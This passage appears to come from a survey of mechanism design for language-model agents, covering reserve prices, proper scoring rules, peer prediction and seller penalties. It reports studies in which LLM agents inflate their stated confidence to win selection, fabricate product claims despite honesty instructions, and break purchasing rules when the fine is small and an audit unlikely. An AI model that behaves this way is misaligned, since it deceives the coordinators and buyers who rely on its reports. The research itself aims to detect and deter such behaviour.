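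Feng and colleagues propose a search that needs less modelling. The seller raises the reserve by about 10% in one random sample of auctions and lowers it by the same amount in another, then moves the reserve in whichever direction earned more revenue. They tested the search on simulated values and on real bid distributions from Google's exchange, but in both cases they assumed how bidders would respond. The tests therefore show only that the search can find a good reserve if bidders respond as assumed.

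### The Lucas critique

Setting a reserve price from logged bids is subject to the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. The reserve in force when bids are logged helps shape them, so bidding may likewise change when the reserve does.

The error from replaying old bids under a new auction rule can be large. *A/B Testing of Auctions* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2016) compares selling one unit with selling two when the winners pay their own bids. If a seller replays the same bids under both rules, selling two units always appears to earn more, but bidders who know that two of them will win have less reason to bid high. With three equilibrium bidders whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, replaying their one-unit bids predicts that a second unit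 will raise revenue from 0.50 to 0.83, but revenue stays at 0.50 once they adjust their bids.

Running each rule on a random subset of auctions doesn't remove the problem if the bidders don't know which rule applies to them. They then bid as if facing a mixture of the two, so neither subset shows what would happen if the seller adopted one rule permanently. A seller testing two reserves should tell each agent which reserve applies before the agent bids, as the exchanges do.

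One way to meet the critique is to infer bidders' values, which don't depend on the policy, from their bids, and then use those values to predict new bids. The standard method assumes that bidders are in equilibrium. *Mechanism Redesign* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2017) estimates the revenue of a new auction directly from bids in the old one, but it makes the same assumption. The assumption fails for GPT-4o. A seller who treated its first-price bid of 0.82 × v as an equilibrium bid among three bidders would infer a value of 1.23 × v and calculate a textbook reserve of 0.615 instead of 0.5.

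The strength of the critique depends on how much agents adjust. GPT-4o barely responded to the payment rule, so it might also ignore the reserve, and replaying its bids could be roughly right. Equilibrium theory might predict GPT-5-mini's response well. Prediction is harder for a model between the two, or for a mixture of agents whose models the seller can't see. All of this evidence comes from auctions without a reserve, so a seller would have to test the prediction first.

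### Bids hidden by an earlier reserve

A log of past auctions is also incomplete, or what statisticians call censored, if those auctions already had a reserve. An agent that can't meet the reserve has no reason to bid, so the seller learns only that its bid would have been below the reserve.

Running more auctions at the same reserve may never reveal the best reserve. Marla, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, construct two value distributions that differ only below a past reserve of 1. The best reserve is 2/3 for one and 1/2 for the other. A seller that has only used a reserve of 1 could not tell the two distributions apart from its records, however many auctions it ran.

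The seller can still tell from the records that the old reserve was too high. It needs the hazard rate, which is the density of bids at a price divided by the share of bids above it, and which measures how fast demand falls as the price rises. Raising the reserve reduces revenue once the reserve times the hazard rate exceeds 1. In the illustration with a bid factor of 0.8, suppose the seller has always used the textbook reserve of 0.5. It sees the 37.5% of bids above 0.5, and the hazard rate just above the reserve is about 3.3. The product is about 1.7, so the seller should lower the reserve.

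To decide how much lower to set the reserve, Marla and colleagues look for the one that minimises the largest possible loss across all distributions that fit the records, assuming that the hazard rate never falls as the price rises. For a given number of bidders and old reserve, the new reserve depends only on the share of missing bids and the hazard rate just above the old reserve. It always lies between the old reserve and 1 divided by that hazard rate. In the illustration, these bounds are 0.3 and 0.5, and the true optimum is 0.4.

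In a test on human bids from eBay auctions of Palm Pilot handheld computers, reusing the opening bid as the reserve lost up to 54% of the best possible revenue. The paper's rule lost less than most of the standard curve-fitting methods, which erred because they assumed the wrong shape for the missing part of the curve.

Marla and colleagues' assumption about the distribution's shape is doubtful for language-model bids that fall into two groups. In the example where 30% of agents bid 0.4 of their value, the hazard rate drops from about 3.5 just below a price of 0.4 to about 1.7 just above it. They also solve versions of the problem with weaker assumptions, but the worst-case losses are larger in those versions.

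A seller can avoid some of the censoring in advance. *Mechanism Redesign* describes a field study in which Ostrovsky and Schwarz set reserves for Yahoo's search advertising slightly below the estimated optimum. Bids just under the optimum remained visible, so the seller could tell later whether the optimum had moved. A secret reserve keeps all the bids visible.

The reserve price also depends on how the platform collects bids. Alcobendas and colleagues found that some advertising bidders kept sending bids below the reserve, even though those bids couldn't win. Zhu and colleagues used prompts that require every agent to return a bid. A platform that did the same would have a more complete log, but it would need to check that an agent with no chance of winning still bid what it would have bid if it could win.

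### Bidders who expect the seller to learn

In a single second-price auction, an agent's bid can't change the reserve it faces. But if the seller uses those bids to set the reserve in later auctions, an agent may pay less later by bidding low now. The second-price auction is then no longer truthful, as *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) points out.

Suppose a seller starts without a reserve and then sets each agent a personal reserve at half the highest bid it has seen from that agent. Two agents have values evenly spread between 0 and 1, and one always bids truthfully. If the other also bids truthfully, it earns an average of 0.167 per auction in the first phase and 0.083 in the second, when it faces a reserve of 0.5. If it instead bids 0.8 of its value throughout, it earns 0.160 in the first phase and 0.103 in the second, when its reserve is only 0.4. Shading its bids therefore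 earns it more overall if the second phase is more than about a third as long as the first.

Sheng and Guo found a similar incentive in their advertising market. When they cut one advertiser's past bids by 20% before refitting the correlation-based rule, that advertiser's profit in the next period rose by 37% and the platform's revenue fell by 3%. They did not count what the lower bids would have cost the advertiser in the first period. Taking an equal average of the new estimates and the previous period's reduced the advertiser's gain to 17%.

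A bidder can do better than shading uniformly. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* proposes that the bidder bid above its value when that value is low, which makes a lower reserve look more profitable to the seller. If every bidder uses such a strategy, they can recover everything they had lost to reserves. In *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019), bidders use machine learning to find ways of shading, so neither the client nor the agent has to work out the theory.

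Sheng and Guo edited the bid history themselves, so no agent in their experiment chose to shade its bids. Shah and colleagues saw no meaningful learning between auctions, so the older models may not discover shading on their own. But a client could tell a model to shade in the system prompt, and a model that can prove why truthful bidding is best in one auction might also see why it isn't best in a series.

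The seller can't tell from the log alone whether underbidding is a habit or a strategy. This matters because lowering the reserve rewards both and gives clients even less reason to correct the habit.

The seller can weaken the incentive to bid low by pooling the bids for many kinds of item, so that each bidder has little influence on any reserve. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) warns that this can lead to a poor reserve, because the pooled bids may not resemble those for the item on sale. The seller can also set each agent's reserve using only the bids of other clients' agents. An agent then can't lower its own reserve by bidding less, but this protection fails if one company controls several accounts.

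## How should a scoring rule be set when reporters gain from overstating?

A strictly proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honest reports if a coordinator also uses the reported confidence to choose whose answer to accept, because being chosen can bring the reporter a fee, more work or influence over the result.

### The cutoff condition

Suppose an agent believes that its answer is right with probability q, but the coordinator will select it only if it reports q + d or more. Selection is worth b to the agent, in the same units as its payoff from the score. With a Brier score of weight η, overstating by d costs the agent ηd² on average, so

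expected gain from overstating = b − ηd²

Zhou and colleagues use this to show that overstating pays whenever b exceeds ηd². The largest overstatement that can pay is therefore √(b/η). If selection is worth 0.05, the weight has these effects:

| Score weight η | Largest overstatement that pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.01 |

Halving the overstatement takes four times the weight η. No finite η removes the incentive altogether, because an agent close enough to the cutoff always gains by crossing it.

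The coordinator may be able to tolerate small exaggerations. If an answer with a 58% chance of being right displaces one with a 60% chance, the coordinator loses little. It could choose the largest overstatement it can accept and set η to b divided by the square of that overstatement. In a contest for a few places, however, rivals' reports determine the cutoff. If rivals exaggerate, the cutoff rises, and an agent that deserved its place may have to exaggerate to keep it.

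A gradual cutoff spreads overstatement across the range of reports. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study agents that report confidence in order to act without human approval, and they allow the chance of approval to rise smoothly with the report. Under a Brier score, the best report then exceeds the agent's belief by b × s ÷ 2η, where s is the increase in the chance of approval per unit of reported confidence. If b is 0.05, η is 1 and the chance of approval equals the report, agents overstate by 0.025 wherever the scale leaves room. A coordinator that knew b could subtract the 0.025, but it would still be approving answers at random, including many weak ones. Lovén and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a sharp cutoff is best for the overseer.

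### How much language models exaggerated

Zhou and colleagues tested six agents at a time, two each on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents proposed sources for 200 web-search queries, and the coordinator selected two agents per query. Each agent first stated its confidence with nothing at stake. Zhou and colleagues then kept the proposals and evidence fixed and asked for each agent's confidence again under different payoffs.

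When selection depended on reported confidence alone, reports rose by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral second request, and 95.8% of the agents that started below the cutoff crossed it. Adding a Brier score reduced the average rise to 0.070 and the share that crossed to 51.6%.

The cutoff condition doesn't explain that improvement. The benefit of selection and the score weight were both 1 in these experiments, and d² is always below 1 for an uncertain agent, so agents gained by crossing the cutoff from any distance. A perfect optimiser would have crossed every time, with or without the Brier score. About half of the agents didn't exaggerate even though they would have gained by it, perhaps because merely mentioning an accuracy score made them more careful.

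The agents exaggerated more when they were shown the expected payoffs. In a second experiment, a tool listed the expected payoff of each permitted report, and the prompt included the rivals' reports. Under the same uncompensated Brier score, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff. If a coordinator tunes η to agents without such a tool, its rule could therefore fail once clients add one.

Improving the agents' calibration doesn't remove the incentive to overstate either. Zhou and colleagues had agents refine their confidence together, which cut their average squared error from 0.414 to 0.198. Software then chose the report that maximised each agent's payoff under the uncompensated Brier score. The selection based on these reports matched the selection based on honest reports in only 2.5% of queries.

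### Taking back the benefit of selection

If the coordinator knows what selection is worth to a reporter, it can deduct that amount from the reporter's score. Zhou and colleagues trace this idea to a 2011 paper by Craig Boutilier and call their version compensated proper scoring.

1. Agents report their confidence, and the coordinator selects the highest reports.
2. The coordinator deducts the benefit of selection, b, from each selected agent's payment.
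3. It checks a random sample of answers, including some from agents it didn't select.
4. It pays each agent whose answer it checked η times the score, divided by the probability of a check.

After the second step, the agent gains nothing from being selected, so only its score matters and it again does best by reporting honestly. Dividing by the chance of a check in the fourth step keeps the average payment the same as if the coordinator had checked everything. With a 30% chance of a check, each checked score is multiplied by about 3.3.

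Zhou and colleagues' own rule, audited pivot scoring, adds two payments. A selected agent earns the value of its place if a check finds its answer correct, again scaled up to account for the answers that go unchecked. The agent also pays for the value that the other agents lose because it was selected, as measured by their reports.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the selected answer is right. An agent believes its answer has a 50% chance of being right, and its only rival reports 60%. If the agent claims 61%, it wins the place, expects to earn 0.50 and pays 0.60 for displacing the rival. It also loses about 0.01 in score at η = 1, for a total expected loss of about 0.11. Under compensated scoring, it would lose only the 0.01.

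The rule still needs the score, because without it every report that leads to the same selection earns the same payoff. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could then report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without reducing its payoff.

With the payoff tool, both compensated rules worked well:

| Rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Selections that matched the honest ones |
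|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The simpler rule produced reports and selections closer to honest ones, while audited pivot scoring had slightly fewer crossings. But the tool calculated expected payoffs from the agent's own initial confidence, so the agent only had to find the largest number in a list and report accordingly. Zhou and colleagues did not test either compensated rule on agents without the tool, so it isn't known whether such agents would understand that they no longer gain from selection.

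Both rules also depend on an accurate value for b. Zhou and colleagues had software choose the best-paying reports when the true benefit was 5% larger or smaller than the amount deducted. Selections matched the honest ones in 46.5% of cases under audited pivot scoring and about 15% under compensated scoring, compared with every case when the deduction was exact.

The cutoff condition shows why such a small error matters. If selection is worth 1 and the coordinator deducts 0.95, the agent keeps 0.05, so under compensated scoring at η = 1 it can gain from overstating by up to 0.22. In the example with one place, audited pivot scoring also charges the agent about d for displacing a better answer. The agent then gains only if d + d² is less than 0.05, which limits the overstatement d to about 0.048.

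A platform can deduct benefits it hands out itself, such as credits or priority for future tasks, but it can't easily deduct what a client gains from a better reputation or business won elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits from their guarantee.

### Reporters who respond roughly to payoffs

If a reporter with belief q follows the quantal response model and gains nothing from selection, the logit formula gives the probability of each report r under a Brier score:

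P(r) is proportional to exp(−λη(r − q)²)

If we ignore the limits at 0 and 1, reports follow a bell curve centred on the belief, with variance 1/(2λη). The variance depends only on the product of the agent's precision λ and the weight η, so doubling either narrows the curve by the same amount.

A benefit from selection multiplies the probability of every report above the cutoff by exp(λb), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. As an illustration, take an agent with λ = 50 per unit of payoff, a belief of 0.5, a cutoff at 0.6 and a benefit of 0.05:

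| η | Typical error without a benefit | Chance of crossing without a benefit | Chance of crossing with a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 16% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.045 | 1.3% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.1% | 1% |

At η = 5, this agent no longer gains from crossing, but it still crosses one time in seven. A coordinator with noisy reporters would therefore need a higher weight than the cutoff condition implies.

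All this assumes that λ stays the same when η changes. An agent might instead respond only to relative payoffs, so that λ falls to a fifth of its value when η rises fivefold. Its typical error would then stay at 0.10 for any η. Raising η would still shrink the benefit of selection relative to the score, and the chance of crossing would fall to about 24% at η = 5. But no η could bring it below 16%, because noise alone would cause that many crossings.

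Zhou and colleagues give a bound that doesn't depend on the logit formula. If honesty is the best policy and an agent's report earns at most δ less than the best one, then

|r − q| ≤ √(δ/η)

An agent that misjudges each payoff by up to 0.05 can lose up to 0.10 this way, because it may overrate one report and underrate another. Its report could then be off by up to 0.32 at η = 1 or 0.14 at η = 5. The bound applies only after compensation, and the coordinator still has to measure δ and check whether it grows with the stakes.

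### Choosing the weight

Zhou and colleagues varied η only in simulation. Software added random errors of about 0.05 to each payoff, then chose the report with the highest resulting payoff. At η = 1, the errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Compensated scoring did as well as audited pivot scoring only when its weight reached about 8.

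That result depends on errors staying constant while payoffs grow. If errors grow in proportion, raising the weight has no effect under compensated scoring, because every payoff and error rises by the same factor and the ranking of reports doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the weight with language models choosing the reports, so their sweep can't show which assumption fits real agents. A coordinator could find out by running the same trial tasks at η = 1 and η = 4. If λ is constant, the spread of reports should be half as large at η = 4.

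It could also try to estimate b from behaviour. Suppose agents on trial tasks are willing to overstate by at most 0.3 when η = 1. By the cutoff condition, selection is worth about 0.09 to them. The estimate would be rough, because Zhou and colleagues found that asking again under neutral conditions moved reports by 0.185 on average. It would also be too low for agents that pass up profitable exaggerations, as many agents in that study did.

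A high weight makes payments vary more, even if the average payment stays the same. The coordinator can subtract a fixed amount from every agent's payment without changing the agents' incentives, but this doesn't narrow the gap between payments for right and wrong answers. Checking rarely increases the variation further. When the coordinator checked each answer with a probability of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full checking on the web task, and 30 times as high on a database task. It checked nobody in more than half of the rounds. With η = 10, a single checked answer could earn a score payment of up to 100, although the benefit that agents were being discouraged from pursuing was only 0.05.

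The evidence therefore consists of behaviour recorded at one weight and simulated predictions at others. Zhou and colleagues did not fit a behavioural model to their agents' reports, use it to choose η and then test that choice on new tasks.

### Do agents report what they act on?

These calculations treat q as a belief the agent holds and could report. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure they used, each agent's initial stated confidence, is only a proxy for q. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated probabilities match the beliefs implied by its decisions.

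The study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on descriptions of patients from four medical tasks, and ran GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning effort. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition as present or absent, or declined to decide. Each task had 200 patients, with five repetitions.

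If a model's stated probability captures everything it knows about the outcome, also using its decision should not improve predictions of that outcome. Among patients to whom it gave a 40% probability of illness, for example, those it diagnosed as ill should be ill no more often than the others. All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed this test. Using the decision as well as the stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis, measured by squared error, by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. The averages for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were uncertain enough that the true improvement could be zero.

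Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models hold more information than they report, though only slightly more for the strongest ones. Random variation could explain part of the gap. Stated probabilities varied by about 0.1 between repetitions, so a decision made in a separate conversation works like a second reading of the same evidence and can add information even if the model withheld nothing. A coordinator could reduce this variation by averaging several reports from the same agent.

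A second test checked whether a higher stated probability led to decisions more favourable to the diagnosis. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, one (Llama on fever) clearly failed, and six were inconclusive. Passing both tests would not prove honesty, since a sophisticated agent could misreport and choose its actions to match.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether naming a scoring rule changes reports. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that its accuracy would be measured by squared error, which is the Brier score as a loss. Reports typically changed by 0.07 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 0.11 with minimal reasoning and 0.09 for DeepSeek-R1, about as much as these models' answers varied anyway. Llama's reports changed by 0.22, more than twice their usual variation.

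The stronger models may already have been reporting their beliefs, so that a proper score gave them no reason to change, or they may have ignored the sentence naming the score. Naming a rule that rewards exaggeration, such as absolute error, would help to separate these explanations, because a model that follows the stated payoff should then move its reports towards 0 or 1. The prompts also offered no benefit from selection, so the results don't show how well a named Brier score would restrain an agent that gains from overstating.

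### Rules fitted to reviewers' preferences

A scoring rule can also be fitted to what its users value, instead of to the reporters' mistakes. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* for written peer reviews of homework, where students' reviews should agree with the instructor's but some points matter more than others.

A language model first turns the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then reads each student's review and records whether the student agrees with each point, disagrees or says nothing about it. Each point has its own scoring rule with six numbers, one for each combination of the three possible reports and two possible truths. Lu and colleagues choose these numbers to bring the total as close as possible to the instructor's grade for the review while keeping the rule proper.

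On 516 reviews from two algorithms classes, the fitted rule typically missed the instructor's grade by about 1.3 points out of 10. Giving every review the same score missed by 1.9, and an earlier proper rule that ignored the grades missed by about 3.1. The fitted rule's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the grades, compared with 0.29 for the earlier rule. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because there were only about 23 reviews per assignment and each extra item on the list adds six numbers to fit.

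The method lets a designer tune a scoring rule while keeping it proper, by making properness a condition of the fit. The guarantee assumes that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows only how often it usually holds, and that the language model reads the reviews well enough. If a high score won the reviewer a place on a later task, the cutoff problem would return, because properness guarantees only that honest reporting maximizes the expected score.

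### Payments when nobody observes the outcome

A Brier score requires a known outcome, and sometimes the coordinator never learns whether an answer was right. Peer prediction instead pays an agent according to how well its answer helps predict other agents' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts this method to language models.

A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of a peer's answer before and after it reads the agent's answer. The agent's score is

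ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If the expert's estimate starts at 0.2, the agent scores 0.92 when its answer raises the estimate to 0.5 and −0.69 when its answer lowers it to 0.1. The procedure repeats this for every pair of agents and every expert, and the experts earn a proper score for their own predictions.

When all agents share the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average score. This guarantee is weaker than a Brier score's, because honesty is an agent's best strategy only if the others are honest too. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for agents with different priors, but it can require a very large pool. For a question with four options, if one answer changes the probability of another by at most a factor of 2.7 and priors differ by at most the same factor,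 their formula requires about 1,500 agents and as many experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. The theorem doesn't cover smaller pools, though they may work in practice.

Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and retrained it on peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. In evaluations, language models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

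These results don't show how an agent would behave if it also gained from being selected, and that gain could outweigh a peer-based payment just as it can outweigh a Brier score. Agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake, in which case one agent's wrong answer predicts the others' very well. The payment would then reward all of them, and the coordinator couldn't detect the mistake without an outcome to check.

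## How should penalties and fees be set for language-model sellers?

A marketplace that charges sellers an entry fee has to know how strongly their agents respond to it. In a quantal response model, the precision λ measures this.

### An entry fee

Suppose that entering the market is worth 1 to an agent before the fee, and staying out is worth nothing. If the fee is x, the logit formula gives the probability of entry as

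p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ(1 − x)))

A perfect optimiser enters whenever the fee is below 1, so the textbook fee is just under 1. At that fee, an agent that follows the logit formula is nearly indifferent, so it enters only about half the time and the platform earns about 0.50.

Raising the fee by a small amount d brings in d more from an agent that enters, which adds p × d on average. It also lowers the probability of entry by λ × p × (1 − p) × d, and each lost entry costs the platform x. At the best fee the two effects are equal, so

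x = 1 ÷ (λ × (1 − p))

Since p itself depends on x, the platform has to solve this numerically:

| Precision λ | Best fee | Probability of entry | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 36% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 88% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 94% | 0.81 |

At λ = 4, the tuned fee earns about 10% more than the textbook fee. The best fee stays between 0.78 and 0.81 for any λ from 4 to 10, so a rough estimate of λ is enough in that range. Below λ = 2, the best fee is more than entry is worth, because the platform profits from agents that enter by mistake. Their clients lose money on every such entry, and the calculation ignores the clients who would leave as a result.

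The platform would see the same entry curve if every agent chose perfectly but clients' values for entry followed a logistic distribution centred on 1. The condition for the best fee is then the reserve-price formula, (1 − F) ÷ f. The fee is the same whether the curve comes from agents' mistakes or from differences in clients' values, but clients lose from their agents' mistakes only in the first case.

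### Fees and deposits tried on agents

No published study appears to have set an entry fee or deposit from a fitted model of language-model sellers. The nearest measured counterpart to λ is the price sensitivity that *PriceBench* (2026) estimated for 28 language models from their bookings, but those models acted as buyers. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) models a platform that sets each period's fees from buyers' and sellers' decisions in the previous period.

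The closest case of tuning concerns taxes. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to simulate 100 workers who chose their weekly hours under an income tax. A planner running on the same model adjusted the rates after seeing the workers' incomes and the results of earlier rates. With seven brackets, the planner's rates raised the study's measure of welfare by 93% over actual US rates, while a grid search over rates raised it by 114%.

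In a version with three tax brackets, Karten and colleagues measured how strongly workers' incomes responded to rate changes and put that figure into a standard formula for optimal taxes. The resulting rates also beat the planner's. The experiment covers most of the tuning cycle, but only for workers running on one model and prompted to maximise a utility. Workers took about 120 simulated steps to settle after each rate change, so a platform that measures revenue right after changing a fee may get a misleading figure.

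Designers of deposits have mostly relied on theory. *AgentCity* (2026) uses formulas to set the stakes that agents must post and leaves testing to a later paper. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) chose a penalty for careless auditors by simulating auditors whose accuracy was fixed, so a higher penalty couldn't make them more careful. In the model in *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting if the seller could earn enough by using the money elsewhere.

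In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used theory to set the size of a deposit, then tested it on GPT-4o sellers. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2, so a seller that passed it off as high-quality earned $6 instead of $4. Sellers could back a high-quality claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so honesty pays better when p exceeds 1/4.

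That threshold treats each unit separately, but each seller had $18 a round for production, enough for nine low-quality units or four high-quality ones. If deposits don't come out of the same budget, a seller that backs all its claims earns 9 × (6 − 8p) by cheating and 16 by being honest, where p is the share of false claims that buyers challenge. Honesty then earns more only if p is above about 53%.

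Across five runs, the deposit option reduced counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. The size of the deposit can't fully explain this, because deposits were optional and buyers bought everything on offer. A profit-maximising seller would have cheated on every unit and posted no deposits. GPT-4o sellers were mostly honest even without the option. When Lei and colleagues told sellers about a price war, the option only reduced counterfeit sales from 9.8 to 8.0. They tested only one deposit schedule, so we can't tell from their data how sellers would respond to a larger or smaller deposit.

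### A penalty based on complaints

A deposit works only if someone can check the claim. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for a platform that can't check claims and sees only complaints. They built simulated markets from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands. Each seller's agent saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Yang and colleagues measured fabrication as the share of added claims that the product's full record didn't support.

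The agents ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under competitive pressure, they fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added, even though their prompts told them to list only genuine attributes. One of the two pressure prompts told agents to ignore generic disclaimers, and they could have read the honesty instruction as one of these. Fabrication was profitable, since language-model buyers comparing an honest listing with one that had invented features chose the false one at least 80% of the time.

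The platform sees a complaint rate D, which mixes two kinds of complaint:

D = (chance that a misled buyer complains) × H + (false-complaint rate) × (1 − H) + noise

H is the harm from fabrication, which the platform can't observe. It grows with the amount of fabrication and with the number of buyers the seller reaches. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which recovers a little every round and falls by

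penalty = c × (1 + s × r) × max(0, D − τ)

A seller with a lower reputation attracts fewer buyers. The base strength c scales every penalty. The threshold τ exempts a complaint rate that even an honest seller would have. The slope s makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations, whose false claims are assumed to draw fewer complaints.

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, τ is 0.075 and s is 3.6. An honest seller has an average complaint rate of 0.05 and pays nothing. If H is 0.5 and 60% of misled buyers complain, D is 0.325, which is 0.25 above the threshold. A seller with no reputation would lose 0.25 × c, and a top-rated seller with the same complaint rate would lose 4.6 times as much.

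### Where the threshold and slope come from

The platform sets τ from complaint rates across all sellers. If many sellers are nearly honest, their rates cluster around the false-complaint rate, while dishonest sellers have higher rates. The platform takes a low quantile of the rates as its estimate of the false-complaint rate and adds a margin. In Yang and colleagues' market, this gives a τ of about 0.075.

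The method works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which is doubtful where agents invent most of the claims they add. If even the least dishonest sellers have complaint rates of 0.20, the platform mistakes that rate for the honest level and, with a 50% margin, doesn't penalise rates up to 0.30. Yang and colleagues suggest using a lower quantile when dishonest sellers are common, but that won't help if almost no sellers are honest. The platform might do better to estimate τ from sellers of distinctive products, because agents rarely fabricated claims when they had little direct competition.

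The threshold protects honest sellers only on average. With a false-complaint rate of 5%, an honest seller with 40 buyers exceeds the 0.075 threshold by chance in about 14% of rounds, compared with about 1% for a seller with 400 buyers. A platform with many small sellers would need to give them a wider margin or count complaints over a longer period.

The slope has a weaker basis. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled. To offset this, they set

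s = (chance of a complaint at r = 0) ÷ (chance of a complaint at r = 1) − 1

A slope of 3.6 therefore means that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about a top-rated one. The platform can't measure this ratio because it never learns which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues say they specified the loss of detection themselves and leave estimating it from audits to later work. A search over values of s and τ gave similar numbers, but it doesn't test the assumption because the simulated buyers already behaved as assumed.

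The slope formula also leaves out the threshold, τ. In the illustration, a misled buyer complains about a top-rated seller only 13% of the time, so a harm of 0.5 produces a complaint rate of about 0.09, barely above τ. Even with the multiplier of 4.6, the top-rated seller loses only 0.07 × c, compared with 0.25 × c for a seller with no reputation that does the same harm. To penalize equal harm equally, a platform would need a steeper slope or a lower threshold for top-rated sellers.

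Yang and colleagues let the platform choose c. Neither τ nor s comes from a fitted model of how agents react to penalties.

### Results, and the message behind them

Honest sellers kept all their sales under Yang and colleagues' penalty. They lost 11% of their sales when the threshold was removed from that penalty, 9% under a flat penalty with c = 3, and 4% under each of three established reputation rules. Yang and colleagues scored each rule by adding the share of misled buyers to the share of sales that honest sellers lost, and their penalty had the lowest total on all four models.

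In that comparison, however, every seller also received a message after any round in which its reputation fell. The message attributed the drop to the last change the seller had made to its listing and instructed the seller to reverse it. In a version with memory, a similar reminder stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds.

To separate the penalty from the message, Yang and colleagues ran four versions of the market:

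- A: no penalty and no message
- B: no penalty, with a neutral message about reviewing the listing
- C: the penalty, with the neutral message
- D: the penalty, with the message to reverse the last change

The neutral message changed fabrication by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the penalty to that message made almost no difference. In the version with memory, fabrication was lower in D than in B by 0.57 ± 0.03 and 0.62 ± 0.04 on the two open models (Gemma and Llama), and by 0.17 ± 0.04 and 0.34 ± 0.04 on the two closed ones (GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini). The ± ranges are 95% intervals across 30 simulated markets. Without memory, sellers started fabricating again once their reputations recovered.

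Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The message triggered by a penalty told sellers what had caused the loss and instructed them to reverse their last change. That usually meant removing added claims, so a seller could become more honest just by following the instruction. The experiment also didn't test the message without a penalty, so the penalty may have mattered only because it triggered the message.

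Explaining the rule worked less well. In another test, the prompt stated every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales. Many sellers then gave this as a reason to remove claims, but fabrication stayed near 0.5, compared with 0.06 to 0.31 with the message to reverse the last change. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that models nearly always chose the best-paying report when the prompt listed each report's expected payoff, but did so much less often when it only described the audit policy.

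### Tuning the size of a penalty

If sellers don't respond to the penalty itself, raising c won't make them more honest. It can still protect buyers, because a dishonest seller loses reputation faster and reaches fewer of them. A platform could reasonably tune c for that purpose, but it shouldn't count on it to deter dishonesty. Yang and colleagues' results don't rule out that a much larger penalty would change behaviour without the message.

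Stating a penalty can reduce compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models a purchasing task in which the cheapest legally certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the certification rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added a $2,400 fine and said that an audit was unlikely, and returned to 100% with a $7,200 fine and a likely audit. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the smaller fine and unlikely audit, while five models still complied every time.

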